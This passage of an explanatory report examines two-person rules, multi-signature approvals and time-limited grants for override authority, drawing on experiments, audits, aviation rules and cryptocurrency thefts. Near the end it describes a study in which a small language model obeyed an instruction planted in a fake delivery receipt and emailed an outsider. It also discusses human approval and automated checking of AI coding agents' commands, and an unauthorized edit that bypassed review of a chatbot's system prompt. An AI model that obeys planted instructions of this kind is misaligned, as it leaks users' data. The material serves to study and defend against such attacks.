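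The crew experiment has weaknesses. The co-pilot was busy with arithmetic and couldn't press the buttons, so a co-pilot who noticed a problem still had to persuade the pilot. The experiment found no significant difference between 48 pairs and 48 individuals, but that doesn't rule out a modest benefit from adding a second person. Still, its layout is uncomfortably close to that of many control rooms, where two people look at the same screens while one has the controls and the other has paperwork. Skitka adds that professional pilots made similar errors in a related two-person simulation, though that study had no one-person group for comparison.

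Neither telling participants that they must verify the aid's directions nor showing the word "Verify" beside every direction significantly reduced errors. Training that explained how people over-rely on automation helped somewhat, lowering the number of wrong instructions followed from 3.84 to 2.59 out of six, but it did not help participants notice events that the aid had missed. That training would cost the delivery company far less than a second operator on every shift, but it would not fix the more dangerous problem, which is that operators have no warning to check when the aid misses an event.

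A second person may also make the first try less hard, which psychologists call social loafing. Skitka cites an experiment by Harkins and Szymanski in which people who had to spot brief flashes on a screen made more than twice as many errors in groups of three as people working alone. In *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018), Cymek found that people also checked an automated system less often when they knew that a partner was monitoring it too.

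People can also miss more errors when their partner is a robot. Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023), in *Lean back or lean in?*, had 42 people search images of circuit boards for defects. Half worked alone, and half received boards that a robot had already inspected and marked. Of the five defects the robot missed, people working after it found 3.3 on average, while people working alone found 4.2.

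Participants in both groups looked over almost all of each board and rated their effort as high. Those working with the robot seem to have looked without paying full attention, and may not have realized it. A supervisor would struggle to detect this kind of loafing, because a log of screens opened and minutes spent would look normal. If the delivery company used an AI system to screen every proposed rule change before the safety officer saw it, the officer might become worse at finding whatever the AI missed.

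### Nurses checking each other's doses

Hospitals provide evidence from trained people doing their own job. Many require two nurses to check a high-risk drug before one of them gives it to a patient. In *A Randomized Controlled Trial on the Effect of a Double Check on the Detection of Medication Errors*, Douglass and colleagues (2018) randomly assigned 43 pairs of emergency and intensive-care nurses to use a single check or a double check while treating a simulated patient. The researchers planted mistakes in the scenario.

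Only 9% of the single-check group noticed a dose that was wrong for the patient's weight, compared with 33% of the double-check group. For a wrong vial, the rates were 54% and 100%. Double-checking caught more errors than we would expect from two nurses checking independently. If one nurse has a 9% chance of catching the wrong dose, two independent nurses should catch it about 17% of the time (1 − 0.91²). The same calculation for the wrong vial gives 79% (1 − 0.46²).

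The formal procedure may have made both nurses slow down, or the small sample may have exaggerated the benefit. The difference for the dosage error could be due to chance, since the confidence interval for the odds ratio runs from 0.9 to 27.7. The trial is still the best evidence here that a second person can catch honest mistakes, but two-thirds of the double-checking nurses missed the wrong dose.

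The nurses in that trial knew that researchers were observing a simulation. *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (Westbrook, Li and colleagues, 2021) reports observations of ordinary work in a children's hospital, where 298 nurses gave 5,140 doses. Hospital policy required a double check for 3,563 of those doses. Nurses double-checked 36 of them (1%) independently. For 92.5%, they did a "primed" check, in which one nurse shared information that could influence the other, for instance by reading out the calculated dose and asking for agreement.

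Where policy required a double check, doses that received one were not significantly less likely to involve an error than doses with an incomplete check or none (odds ratio 0.89, confidence interval 0.65 to 1.21). Nearly all the checks were primed, so this result provides almost no evidence about independent checks.

Where double-checking was optional, the odds of an error were 29% lower when nurses chose to do it. This may be partly because nurses who choose to ask for a check are more careful in general. People may also check more thoroughly when they have a particular doubt than when policy makes them check everything. If so, requiring two approvals for every minor action could make approving a habit and weaken the approvals that matter.

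### Making the second check independent

Suppose a control room supervisor wants to raise the speed limit on a stretch of road from 30 to 50 km/h after roadworks end. In a primed check, the supervisor tells the safety officer that the road is clear, shows the new limit and asks for approval. In an independent check, the safety officer looks at the road's current camera images and the city's works register, writes down a suitable limit and only then sees the supervisor's figure.

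If the two figures match, the officer has confirmed the limit from the original evidence. If the officer writes 30 and the supervisor wants 50, they have found a disagreement that the officer could easily have missed after seeing the supervisor's figure first. The procedure also makes dishonesty harder, because an approver who plans to go along with a wrongful request must first invent a matching answer. The procedure does not help if the works register is wrong.

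Nurses are more comparable than students to people who hold override authority. They have professional training, work under time pressure and know that a mistake can kill. But a prescription usually gives nurses a correct answer to check against, whereas an operator deciding whether to stop a vehicle may have only a blurred camera image and a few seconds. Nurses also double-check doses many times a week. A safety officer who reviews two rule changes a month would probably be less likely to agree out of habit, but would have less practice at spotting errors.

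The nurses' double checks took 6.4 minutes on average. The delivery company could easily wait that long to set a new speed limit, but not to make an emergency stop.

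## The record of two-person and multi-signature rules in use

Organisations that adopt two-person rules seldom run experiments on them. However, their audits, accident reports and records of thefts can show whether people follow the rule once it exists, which a laboratory game cannot.

### Two-person access at the NSA

Between August 2012 and May 2013, Edward Snowden, a contractor for the US National Security Agency (NSA) in Hawaii, copied about 1.5 million classified and sensitive documents. The NSA responded with 40 "Secure-the-Net" initiatives, one of which required two-person access to its data centres and machine rooms. In June 2015 it told the congressional intelligence committees that it had completed 34 of the 40.

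The Department of Defense Office of Inspector General's *NSA Should Take Additional Steps in Its Privileged Access-Related Secure-the-Net Initiatives* (2016), an outside check requested by Congress, covers seven initiatives concerning people with more access than ordinary users, such as system administrators. The auditors visited four sites, read the entry procedures and logs, and tried to get into the server racks.

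The auditors concluded that the NSA had only partly implemented the two-person rule. Staff followed consistent procedures when deciding who could enter. But at three of the four sites, the auditors saw unlocked server racks and other sensitive equipment, and the NSA had no guidance on managing the keys. Unlocked racks weaken a two-person rule at the door, because once two people are inside, one can reach a server while the other looks elsewhere.

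FCW's *Watchdog* (2017) reported that the NSA had at least partly implemented four of the seven initiatives. It had not effectively implemented the other three, which were to monitor privileged users with software, to reduce their number, and to let fewer people move data on removable media. Before the theft, the NSA had not known how many people were in either group. Its manually kept list of people with data-transfer rights had become corrupted. The agency made everyone reapply for those rights, treated the new total as a reduction from an estimate it could not support, and declared the work complete. The number of people with those rights rose for the next 12 months.

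The NSA agreed with the recommendations but described its progress as "a good news story". It said it had acted urgently and that no measure could remove all insider risk. The Department of Defense Office of Inspector General accepted that some of the risk had fallen.

The audit checked whether the controls were in place, not whether anyone tried to misuse access or whether the controls stopped them. The auditors did not choose the four sites at random, so the unlocked racks at three of them cannot be used to estimate how common the problem was across the agency. The audit also does not show that two-person access would have stopped Snowden, because an administrator who can copy files over the network does not need to enter the machine room. Its clearest lesson is that an organisation can report a two-person rule as fully implemented while the equipment it protects is unlocked. The delivery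 company's auditor should therefore try to make an unapproved change as well as read the policy that forbids it.

### A second person in the cockpit

Pilots override an airliner's autopilot by changing its settings. On March 24, 2015, the co-pilot of Germanwings flight 9525 waited for the captain to leave the cockpit, then locked the reinforced door and set the autopilot to descend. The captain could not get back in. About ten minutes later the aircraft hit a mountain in the French Alps, killing all 150 people aboard.

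EASA, the European Union's aviation safety regulator, soon issued a temporary recommendation, *SIB 2015-04* (2015), that airlines keep at least two authorised people in the cockpit at all times or take equivalent measures.

Under this rule, a flight attendant usually comes in when one pilot leaves, but unlike a second signatory, the attendant does not approve the remaining pilot's actions. The attendant cannot fly the aircraft and can mainly help by opening the door. That might well have saved the Germanwings flight, because the descent was slow, but it would do little against a pilot who put the aircraft into a steep dive.

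EASA surveyed the industry about the rule in early 2016 and received almost 3,800 responses, 86% of them from individual pilots. To keep those pilots from dominating the results, it also analysed a weighted group of 268 respondents, made up of every airline, national authority and trade association that had replied, plus a sample of individuals. According to EASA's *Summary of survey results* (2016), 81 of the 268 (30%) considered the measures effective and appropriate, 165 (62%) did not, and 22 had no opinion.

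Respondents who thought the rule created new risks most often named harm to security. They also mentioned distraction and extra work and stress for cabin crew. As alternatives, they most often suggested better medical and psychological checks on pilots and changes to how the door locks. EASA warned that these opinions might not represent the industry. Some pilots may also have resented a rule that treated them as suspects. The security objection still has some merit, because every swap opens the reinforced door and lets another person into the cockpit.

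In July 2016 EASA relaxed the recommendation. Airlines were now to assess the risks themselves, and *Minimum Cockpit Occupancy* (Claros, 2016) points out that the new bulletin let them decide whether and how to apply the rule.

On May 18, 2026, EASA went back to recommending two authorised people in the cockpit at all times, though the recommendation is still not mandatory (*Minimum Cockpit Occupancy*, 2026). The main reason it gives is that a pilot left alone may fall ill. It lists four serious events from the past fifteen years in which one pilot was alone, including a 2024 Lufthansa flight whose co-pilot lost consciousness while the captain was out of the cockpit.

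The new version addresses several of the 2016 objections. The attendant should have more than 12 months' experience with the airline and must not sit in a pilot's seat. Senior cabin crew should stay in the cabin so they are available if an emergency occurs there. Airlines should keep the door open as briefly as possible and train attendants to recognise obvious incapacitation. An airline can still do without the second person if it documents an equally safe alternative.

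Of the four cases, EASA's also comes closest to offering a comparison. EASA cites experience in countries that require two people in the cockpit, including the United States, China and Japan, and at European airlines that adopted the rule voluntarily. It concludes that any new safety risks from the rule have not outweighed the risk of a pilot being locked out. But EASA publishes no incident rates for airlines with and without the rule, so outsiders can't check how strong the evidence is.

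The case for the rule now depends more on the risk of illness than on the risk of deliberate harm. At the delivery company, too, a supervisor alone on a night shift is probably more likely to collapse than to sabotage the fleet. A second person in the room would help in either case, but a second signature from someone at home would help only against sabotage.

### Accounts that need several signatures

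Many cryptocurrency accounts require signatures from at least *k* of *n* separate keys, held by different people or computers. Transactions are public and usually irreversible, so thefts are easy to count.

Ronin, a payment network built for the online game *Axie Infinity*, required five of nine signatures. In March 2022 thieves took about $620 million from it. Sky Mavis, the company behind the game, controlled four of the nine keys and could obtain a fifth signature through an old delegation that nobody had revoked, so anyone who compromised that one company could act alone. The theft went unnoticed for six days. Ronin later raised its threshold, which helps only if different organisations hold the additional keys.

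Bybit, a cryptocurrency exchange, lost about $1.5 billion in February 2025 from an account that required three signatures. The signers had separate keys and approved the transaction themselves, but they all saw the same false description of it. A fourth signer relying on the same display would probably have signed too. Only a check that didn't rely on that display, such as decoding the transaction on a separate device, could have exposed the deception.

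A high signature threshold does not prove that the signers are independent either. Chainflip, a service for exchanging one cryptocurrency for another, required signatures from 100 of its 150 validators (the computers that run the service) and replaced its key every three days. It still lost about $12 million, according to White's *Chainflip loses $12 million to apparent key compromise*. Chainflip said it had identified how the key became exposed but did not publish the explanation. A thief is very unlikely to have compromised 100 validators separately, so the cause was almost certainly something they shared.

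The largest theft on record did not involve a two-person or multi-signature rule. *How the Biggest Theft in History Happened* (Donnelly, 2026) recounts how thieves took about $6.3 billion from the exchange Binance on October 29, 2026. To pay customers quickly, exchanges keep some money in accounts that can approve withdrawals without human involvement. Companies had frozen about 44% of the stolen money by the next day. The theft is not evidence of how well human signers work, but it illustrates the risk of leaving them out for the sake of speed.

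These cases are a good guide to decisions such as restarting a fleet, where approvers have time to deliberate and a mistake has serious consequences. They are much less useful for emergency stops. They also cannot show that accounts with several signers are less safe than accounts with one, because owners tend to require several signatures for their largest holdings, which also attract thieves the most.

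### The bypassed review at xAI

Grok is a chatbot made by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. Its behaviour depends partly on a system prompt, standing instructions that the model receives with each user's message. Editing the prompt is a rule change of the kind described at the start, because it affects every later answer.

At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on May 14, 2025, somebody edited the prompt for the Grok account on the social network X to make it give a particular response on a political topic. Grok began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout* reproduces a statement in which xAI called the edit unauthorized and said someone had circumvented its existing code review for prompt changes.

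xAI announced three measures. It would publish Grok's prompts on GitHub, a website for sharing code, add checks so that employees could not change the prompt without review, and set up a team to watch for problems around the clock. The added checks are the only one of the three that could prevent an unauthorized change, since publication and monitoring can only help people notice one afterwards. Publication also depends on the published prompt matching the one in use, because someone who can bypass the review might also be able to leave the public copy unchanged.

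By xAI's own account, the company had a review process, but at least one person could act without it. Peer review of the kind Amazon introduced after the Kiro incident would have the same weakness if the live system still accepted unreviewed changes. The delivery company's vehicles should therefore refuse any new setting that lacks two valid approvals, however the setting is sent.

This was xAI's second such explanation in three months. In February 2025, Grok briefly censored sources that discussed Musk and President Donald Trump spreading misinformation, and an xAI co-founder blamed an employee's unapproved change, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*. Any changes xAI made after February did not prevent another unapproved edit in May.

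In July 2025, members of a US congressional task force asked xAI which of its promised checks it had put in place (*Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism*, 2025). The NSA's list of completed initiatives raised the same question.

VentureBeat noted that xAI had not named the person responsible or explained how the edit got past the approval process. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether someone forged an approval, used a route that had no review, or misused emergency access. Each would need a different remedy. For instance, stronger login security might stop a forged approval but wouldn't add review to a route that lacked it.

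### Sagan's case against adding guards

After September 11, 2001, the United States rushed to put more guards at its nuclear sites. Sagan (2004), in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, argued that extra guards could make the sites less secure. Much of his argument also applies to approvers.

Sagan's first concern was common-mode error, his term for a common-cause failure, which an added component can itself set off. Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)* reprints his example of an aircraft on which 40% of engine failures destroy every other engine. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each engine has a 10% chance of failing and the aircraft can fly on one. With *n* engines, the probability of a crash is:

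1 − 0.96ⁿ + 0.06ⁿ

The first two terms give the probability that at least one engine fails destructively, and the last gives the probability that all of them fail harmlessly. The total probability is 10% with one engine, 8.2% with two and 11.5% with three, so an aircraft with three engines is less safe than an aircraft with one. Similarly, each added guard could be working for the attackers.

Sagan also warned of social shirking, his term for the social loafing that the monitoring experiments found, and of overcompensation, in which people take larger risks because they trust a backup. In his account of the 1986 Challenger disaster, managers at the booster's manufacturer dropped their objections to a cold-weather launch after an official reminded them that a second rubber seal backed up the first. The cold weakened both seals, and the shuttle was lost. A supervisor makes a similar error by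 proposing a doubtful rule change on the assumption that the safety officer will catch any mistake.

In *With safety and security, more can be less*, Norman (2004) added that conscientious staff will defeat a safeguard that stops them from working, for example by propping open a locked door. This might explain why someone would leave a server rack unlocked or skip a code review, though neither the NSA audit nor xAI's statement establishes a motive.

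### How strong the argument is

Some replies to Sagan accept that these dangers exist but question how large they are. *Redundancy in Designs* (Yellman, 2006) says that Sagan's article overemphasized them. *On the value of redundancy subject to common-cause failures* (Hoepfer, Saleh and Marais, 2009) argues that the value of a backup depends on how common shared failures are, and that engineers should work to reduce those failures instead of dismissing backups in general.

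Bunn (2004) gave the most detailed reply, in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*. He agreed that more guards could do harm and added reasons of his own, such as overtired staff and rushed background checks. But he pointed out that a very small guard force may not have enough people to operate a two-person rule. A larger force can also survive one traitor more easily. If one of five guards helps three attackers, the defenders are in serious trouble, but if one of 20 does, it should make little difference.

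Bunn also showed how much depends on the assumed amount of shirking. In Sagan's model, one guard is 75% effective, and each added guard takes 15 percentage points off everyone's effectiveness. Bunn tried reducing each guard's effectiveness by a proportion instead. If *e* is the effectiveness of each of *n* guards, and any one of them can stop an attack, the combined effectiveness is 1 − (1 − *e*)ⁿ. This gives the following results:

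| Number of guards | Each loses 15 points per added guard | Each loses 15% per added guard | Each loses 5% per added guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% |
| 4 | 76% | 92% | 98% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% | 99% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% |

A second guard improves security in every column, including the one based on Sagan's own assumption. The columns first diverge at the third guard. For a second guard to add nothing, each guard's effectiveness would have to fall from 75% to 50%. That is a large drop but perhaps a possible one, since pairs did no better than individuals in the simulated flights described earlier. Bunn's main point was that there was no public data on how strong these effects were.

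Ghaffarzadegan's *How a System Backfires* simulates all three of Sagan's mechanisms. Infiltration by insiders made security decline as the guard force grew, and shirking made the decline worse. Overcompensation did not cause a decline by itself, but it left the site more vulnerable to infiltration. The simulation mostly takes its mechanisms from Sagan, so it can show that his argument is internally consistent but not that real guards behave this way.

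The argument about traitors applies less to approvers than to guards, because a corrupt guard with a weapon and keys can do damage alone, while a corrupt second approver can't make a two-signature rule change alone. The danger comes from allowing more people to approve, since each is another person to bribe or deceive. Sagan's warning therefore applies in full if the delivery company moves from two-of-three to two-of-six. If the company starts requiring two signatures instead of one without lengthening the list of approvers, the main worries are shirking and overcompensation.

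The thefts fit the reply that poor independence is the problem. At Ronin one company could produce five signatures, and at Bybit all the signers relied on the same false information. But if people explain every failure this way, no failure can count against the rule. It is fairer to judge the rule by how often organisations achieve independence in practice. The nurses described earlier did so for only 1% of the doses that required a double check.

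### The missing denominator

The failure rate of a two-person rule is the number of wrongful acts that got past it divided by the number attempted. Journalists and auditors find some of the failures, but hardly anyone records the attempts. A refused request seldom becomes an incident report, and a person who gives up after learning that a colleague must also sign leaves no trace. Three known failures could mean that a rule stopped nothing, if there were three attempts, or that it stopped 99% of attempts, if there were 300.

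For this reason failures are over-represented in the public record, and the failures it includes are mostly conspicuous ones. People noticed the change to Grok quickly because the chatbot kept raising an inflammatory subject in unrelated conversations. An edit that slightly altered its answers about one company's products might have gone unnoticed for months.

Sagan said in CISAC's *Insider Threats* (2017), the transcript of a Stanford University panel, that his exchange with Bunn had made them both realise how little good empirical work existed on insiders. Bunn and Sagan's *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* cites a database in which guards were responsible for 41% of insider thefts at guarded non-nuclear facilities. The figure does not show what share of guards steal, or how many thefts guards prevented.

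Near misses don't settle whether these rules work, because people can read them either way. A Hudson Institute paper on nuclear false alarms quotes Sagan's name for this problem, "the catch 22 of close calls". If a safety officer refuses a forged request at the last moment, one manager may conclude that the rule works, while another may conclude that the forger was one signature away from success.

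Comparing theft rates for different kinds of account requires knowing how much money each kind held. Suppose that accounts with several signers hold 20 times as much money as accounts with one, and lose five times as much to thieves. They would get most of the headlines, but would lose only a quarter as much per dollar held. None of the reports on the Ronin, Bybit, Chainflip and Binance thefts gives the total held in each kind of account.

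Airline crashes are counted more reliably, but there are too few of them to show whether a rule works. Two of the four events on EASA's list were deliberate crashes, the Germanwings flight and a LAM Mozambique Airlines flight in 2013. If such crashes happen on average twice in 15 years, the expected number in a decade is 4/3, and the probability of a decade with none is *e*^(−4/3), or about 26%, even if no rule changes. A decade without such a crash after 2016 would therefore have been weak evidence about whether EASA was right to relax its recommendation.

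The NSA could not have made a proper before-and-after comparison either, because it did not know how many people had privileged access when Snowden took the documents. Before introducing a rule, an organisation needs to start counting the people with access, the requests they make and the requests that others refuse.

The delivery company could also stage its own attempts. Bunn recommended using mock attacks on nuclear sites to measure how well guard forces of different sizes perform. Similarly, the company's auditor could occasionally plant a request for a harmful rule change and record whether the second approver refuses it. A technical block would keep the change from reaching any vehicle.

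A few tests would not be enough. If approvers refused all 12 planted requests in a year, the true rate of wrongful approval could still be as high as 22% at 95% confidence, because 0.78¹² is about 0.05. With 60 refusals in a row, that upper limit falls to about 5%. The approvers must also be unable to tell the planted requests from real ones. Guards at nuclear sites know when a mock attack is taking place, and Bunn acknowledged that this always makes the tests somewhat unrealistic.

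## Grants that expire

Standing authority, which people hold whether or not they currently need it, builds up easily because it lasts until somebody notices that it is no longer needed. A time-limited grant expires even if everyone forgets about it.

### From request to review

Suppose the delivery company wants its six operators, who cannot yet change any rule, to be able to change speed limits in bad weather. It could give all six permanent authority to do so, or it could make them request the authority for an hour at a time. Security engineers call the second option just-in-time access.

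At 06:10, an operator sees two vehicles skid on a bridge. The operator requests authority over speed limits in the northern district, giving the reason as "ice on the river bridge, vehicles 31 and 88 skidded". A supervisor checks the camera images and approves the request at 06:14. The operator activates the grant with a hardware key at 06:15, which starts its one-hour limit. If nobody activates an approved grant, it gives no authority. At 07:05, the console warns that ten minutes remain, and the operator can request a renewal or let the grant end at 07:15. Later that week, the auditor compares the stated reason with the weather records and the changes the operator made.

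The stated reason is most useful to the auditor, who can check whether vehicle 88 skidded. Nobody can check a reason like "weather".

Operators should keep the power to stop a vehicle permanently, because an emergency stop can't wait five minutes for a grant.

Someone with authority over speed limits for an hour can still make many different changes. *Sovereign Execution Broker* (2026) describes how conventional systems check a person's identity or approval ticket and then open a time-limited session. Its design for controlling AI agents instead ties each credential to one signed action, and the agent can use it only once. At the delivery company, the supervisor would approve only "30 km/h on the river bridge". This leaves much less room for misuse, but the operator would need a new approval to change the limit to 20 km/h.

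### Leases and clocks

In *Leases*, Gray and Cheriton (1989) worked out how expiring grants could let workstations keep local copies of shared files without using outdated ones. A central server gives a workstation a lease on a file for, say, ten seconds, during which nobody may change the file unless the workstation agrees. If the workstation crashes or loses its connection, the server waits for the lease to run out.

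Similarly, the control room can't reach a delivery vehicle in a tunnel to withdraw an operator's authority, but the grant will still expire if the vehicle itself times it.

Gray and Cheriton also calculated how long a lease should be. If a workstation reads a file *R* times per second and its lease lasts *t* seconds, it has to contact the server for about one read in every 1 + *Rt*. They measured 0.864 reads per second on their system, so a ten-second lease cut these contacts by about 90%. Total server load was then only 4.5% higher than with leases that never expired.

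An operator who changes speed limits four times an hour during a storm needs one request for every two changes with a 15-minute grant, one for every five with a one-hour grant, and one for every 33 with an eight-hour grant. Most of the reduction in requests comes from lengthening the grant to one hour. Extending it to eight hours saves relatively few more requests and keeps the authority live for eight times as long.

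Expiry also depends on clocks that agree. In Gray and Cheriton's model, the holder can safely use a lease for

*t*ₕ = max(0, *t*ₛ − *d* − ε)

where *t*ₛ is the term set by the server, *d* is the time the message takes to arrive and ε is an allowance for disagreement between the clocks. If the control room issues a one-hour grant at 14:00:00, the message takes two seconds and the allowance is five seconds, the vehicle should accept commands for 59 minutes and 53 seconds after the message arrives. It then stops accepting them at 14:59:55, five seconds before the control room considers the grant over.

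A slow clock in the vehicle is dangerous because the vehicle keeps obeying an operator whose authority has ended. A fast clock in the control room is also dangerous, because the control room might give the authority to a second operator while the first is still using it. The opposite errors end a grant too early. For shared files, this only generates some extra messages, but for an override, an operator can lose authority just when it is needed. Gray and Cheriton's file-sharing result therefore applies only in part, and a large allowance for clock error can do more harm here than it did in their case.

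The control room can reduce the problem of mismatched clocks by sending the length of the grant instead of its end time, because the clocks then need only run at about the same speed. A clock that drifts by 50 parts per million is off by less than a fifth of a second after an hour. A thief who can set a vehicle's clock back can still extend a stolen grant, so the vehicle should count down on a timer that nobody can reset remotely.

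### When a grant ends during an intervention

Suppose that at 07:14, one minute before the grant ends, the operator lowers the speed limit on the bridge from 50 to 10 km/h because firefighters are standing in the road. If the software cancels every change when the grant ends, the vehicles will accelerate towards the firefighters. If it cancels nothing, a limit that an operator wrongly raised can stay in place for months.

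The company could keep a change that makes the vehicles more cautious in place until somebody ends it, but have a change that loosens a limit expire with the grant. The software should still alert a supervisor to every change that remains after its grant expires, because a van moving very slowly on a fast road is also a hazard.

Expiry is more dangerous while somebody is steering. If a supervisor is guiding a vehicle over a level crossing and the grant runs out, the vehicle may stop on the tracks. Setting two deadlines would prevent this. From time T, the supervisor can no longer begin a manoeuvre, but can finish one already under way until T + *g*. After that, the vehicle must enter a state the company has defined in advance, such as driving itself to the nearest place where it can park off the road.

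The company has to choose that state carefully. "Keep doing the last thing ordered" might be acceptable for a speed limit but would be disastrous for a steering command, and "stop at once" would be unsafe on the level crossing. The extra time *g* must also be short, or a malicious supervisor could begin a long journey one second before T. A minute would probably be enough for a level crossing. No sensible value of *g* would be long enough for a ship several days from port, so the next master has to take over before the first one's authority ends.

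### How much misuse a shorter grant prevents

If the company's six operators had permanent authority to change speed limits, they would hold it for 6 × 8,760 = 52,560 person-hours a year, mostly while asleep or off duty. Thirty one-hour grants a month would reduce that to 30 × 12 = 360 person-hours a year, or 0.7% as much.

Misuse would fall to 0.7% of its former level only if it occurred at random times. This is nearly true of a thief who steals one operator's login and tries it immediately, but not of one who waits for the operator to receive a grant. Thirty grants a month come to 60 a year for each operator, so if they arrive at random, the chance that a particular operator receives at least one in a given week is 1 − *e*^(−60 × 7/365), or about 68%.

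| Who misuses the authority | Chance that the authority is available |
|---|---|
| A thief who tries a stolen login once, at a random moment | 0.7% |
| A thief who keeps the login for a week and waits for a grant | 68% |
| An operator who requests a grant in order to misuse it | Whatever share of such requests the supervisor approves |

The clock does not restrain the operator in the last row at all, because an hour is ample time to raise every speed limit in the city. Let *s* be the share of attempted misuse that comes at random times, and let *a* be the probability that a supervisor approves a request from someone who means to misuse the grant. If all other attempts come from people who request grants, the fraction of misuse that remains is:

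0.007*s* + *a*(1 − *s*)

If half of all attempts come at random times and supervisors approve four in five wrongful requests, about 40% of the misuse remains. Halving every grant to 30 minutes would barely change that figure. Persuading supervisors to approve only half of the wrongful requests would reduce it to about 25%.

Time-limited grants also make misuse easier to detect, a benefit that the person-hours don't measure. When nobody has permanent authority, any attempt to change a speed limit without a grant is suspicious, and the software can raise an alarm. Requesting a grant also puts the operator's name, the time and a reason in the log, so an operator who misuses the grant is more likely to be caught. Both safeguards depend on somebody reading the alarms and the log.

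### Evidence on expiry itself

There is little direct evidence that expiry reduces misuse. *The Data Enclave Advantage* (2025) argues for just-in-time access on the grounds that identity and access management failures, often due to broad standing permissions, are the most frequent threat in cloud breaches. But nearly every company has standing permissions, so they would turn up in most breaches even if they did little harm. A useful study would compare breach rates at similar companies with and without standing permissions, but no independent study seems to have published those rates.

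In *CreepScope*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) varied how long permissions lasted while holding the task constant, though they studied software agents. They counted one unit of exposure for each permission an agent could use at a step that did not need it. Suppose an agent must read a file, change a setting and then send a message, and each step needs a different permission. If the agent has all three permissions throughout, it has two unnecessary ones at each step, for a total of six. If it gains each permission when first needed and keeps it, the total is three. If it has each permission only during the step that needs it, the total is zero.

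Across 12 simulated tasks, the average totals were 26, 13 and 0. The zero follows from the design, because the software knew in advance exactly which permission each step required, whereas control room operators in a storm do not.

Yu and colleagues then had a small language model, Qwen2 7B, handle a simulated email task. After the model sent an approved message, it received a fake delivery receipt containing an instruction to send another message to an outsider. The model tried to do so in all 12 trials that included the receipt. It succeeded in all nine trials in which it still had permission to send, and failed in all three in which that permission had expired once the approved message was sent. It completed its proper task every time.

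These trials isolate the effect of expiry, but repeated runs produced identical sequences of actions, so the trials amount to little more than a single example. They also exclude stolen credentials and malicious administrators. They show that expiry can stop someone from exploiting leftover authority, the case where it should work best. No study seems to isolate the effect of expiry on misuse by people who hold override authority.

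### When approval becomes a habit

If a supervisor approves every request, requiring approval for a grant offers little protection against the operator who requests it. The best recent figures come from Claude Code, Anthropic's AI agent for writing and running software, which by default used to ask the user's permission before running commands or changing files. Users approved 93% of these requests, according to Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion*. Anthropic blamed "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve, in *How we built Claude Code auto mode*.

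Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that the approval rate for permission requests was 97% by August 2026. Most commands are harmless, so a high rate does not itself prove carelessness. Anthropic therefore paid 1,053 professional testers to use the agent and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

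People also turned single permissions into standing ones. Anthropic found that 62% of users had switched off the checks at some point or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off. Operators at the delivery company who are tired of hourly requests might press for grants that last a whole shift, and tired supervisors might agree.

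Shorter grants reduce the time in which authority is live, but they also increase the number of requests, so each request may get less attention. Thirty requests a month is about one a day, so the company's supervisors are far below 50 in a session. If every speed change needed its own approval, a stormy night could bring them much closer.

Users rejected 39% of the plans the agent presented for approval, but only 3% of its requests to run a command. Part of this gap is probably due to people disagreeing with plans for reasons unrelated to danger. Still, the gap is a reason to have the supervisor approve a whole plan, such as lower limits on six named roads until the ice melts, instead of a long series of small requests.

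Replacing the approver made a much larger difference. An automated checker blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 89%. The human testers caught about 5% of the 116 it missed, so requiring approval from both would have stopped only six more commands than the checker alone. The testers did even worse on the commands the checker missed than on the rest, which is another sign that two approvers are often not independent.

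Anthropic published these results to explain why it was making the automated checker the default, so it has an interest in them. The testers also worked in an artificial environment where none of their own code was at risk. Among real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the checker involved serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested. Users had chosen their own mode, however, so other differences between them could explain part of the gap.

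The comparison with override grants is also imperfect. A Claude Code user approves a machine's request and usually wants the task finished, while a supervisor approves a colleague's request and may have no stake in it. But refusing a colleague can be awkward for the supervisor, because the two still have to work together.

### Renewing national emergencies

Under the US National Emergencies Act of 1976, a president who declares an emergency gains access to special powers. The emergency ends after one year unless the president publishes a notice continuing it, according to the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *One Year of Trump's Energy Emergency in Context and in Court* (2026). These are political powers over sanctions, trade and troops, so the Act is of little help in deciding how fast a vehicle should stop. But it is an example of an expiring grant that its holder can renew.

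The Brennan Center's *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act* lists 91 emergencies up to June 2026, of which at least 38 had ended. Presidents ended 32 by order, though several of those orders replaced one emergency with another. Congress ended one, the COVID-19 emergency, in 2023. Only five appear to have lapsed because nobody renewed them, and one of those lapses had little effect because an emergency declared a year earlier already protected the same Russian assets.

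The oldest US national emergency still in force dates from November 14, 1979, ten days after the seizure of the US embassy in Tehran. The president extended it for another year on November 3, 2026. The Federal Register notice *Continuation of the National Emergency With Respect to Iran* (2026) states that "our relations with Iran have not yet normalized" and that work on agreements from January 1981 continues. The 2024 and 2025 notices give the same two reasons in the same words, although a conflict in Iran disrupted global energy markets between the 2025 and 2026 notices.

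Other renewals suggest just as little reconsideration. In September 2026, President Trump renewed the emergency declared after the September 11, 2001 attacks for the 25th consecutive time (Zhang, 2026, *Trump Renews Post-9/11 National Emergency for 25th Year in a Row*). In January, he continued five declarations with a single notice (AILA, 2026, *President Trump Issues Continuation of Multiple National Emergencies*). He also extended an energy emergency that month without further explanation (Diamond, 2026, *One Emergency After Another*).

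The yearly deadline has rarely ended an emergency, though some of these emergencies may well deserve renewal. Sanctions often need to last for years, and the Act gives presidents a convenient legal basis for them.

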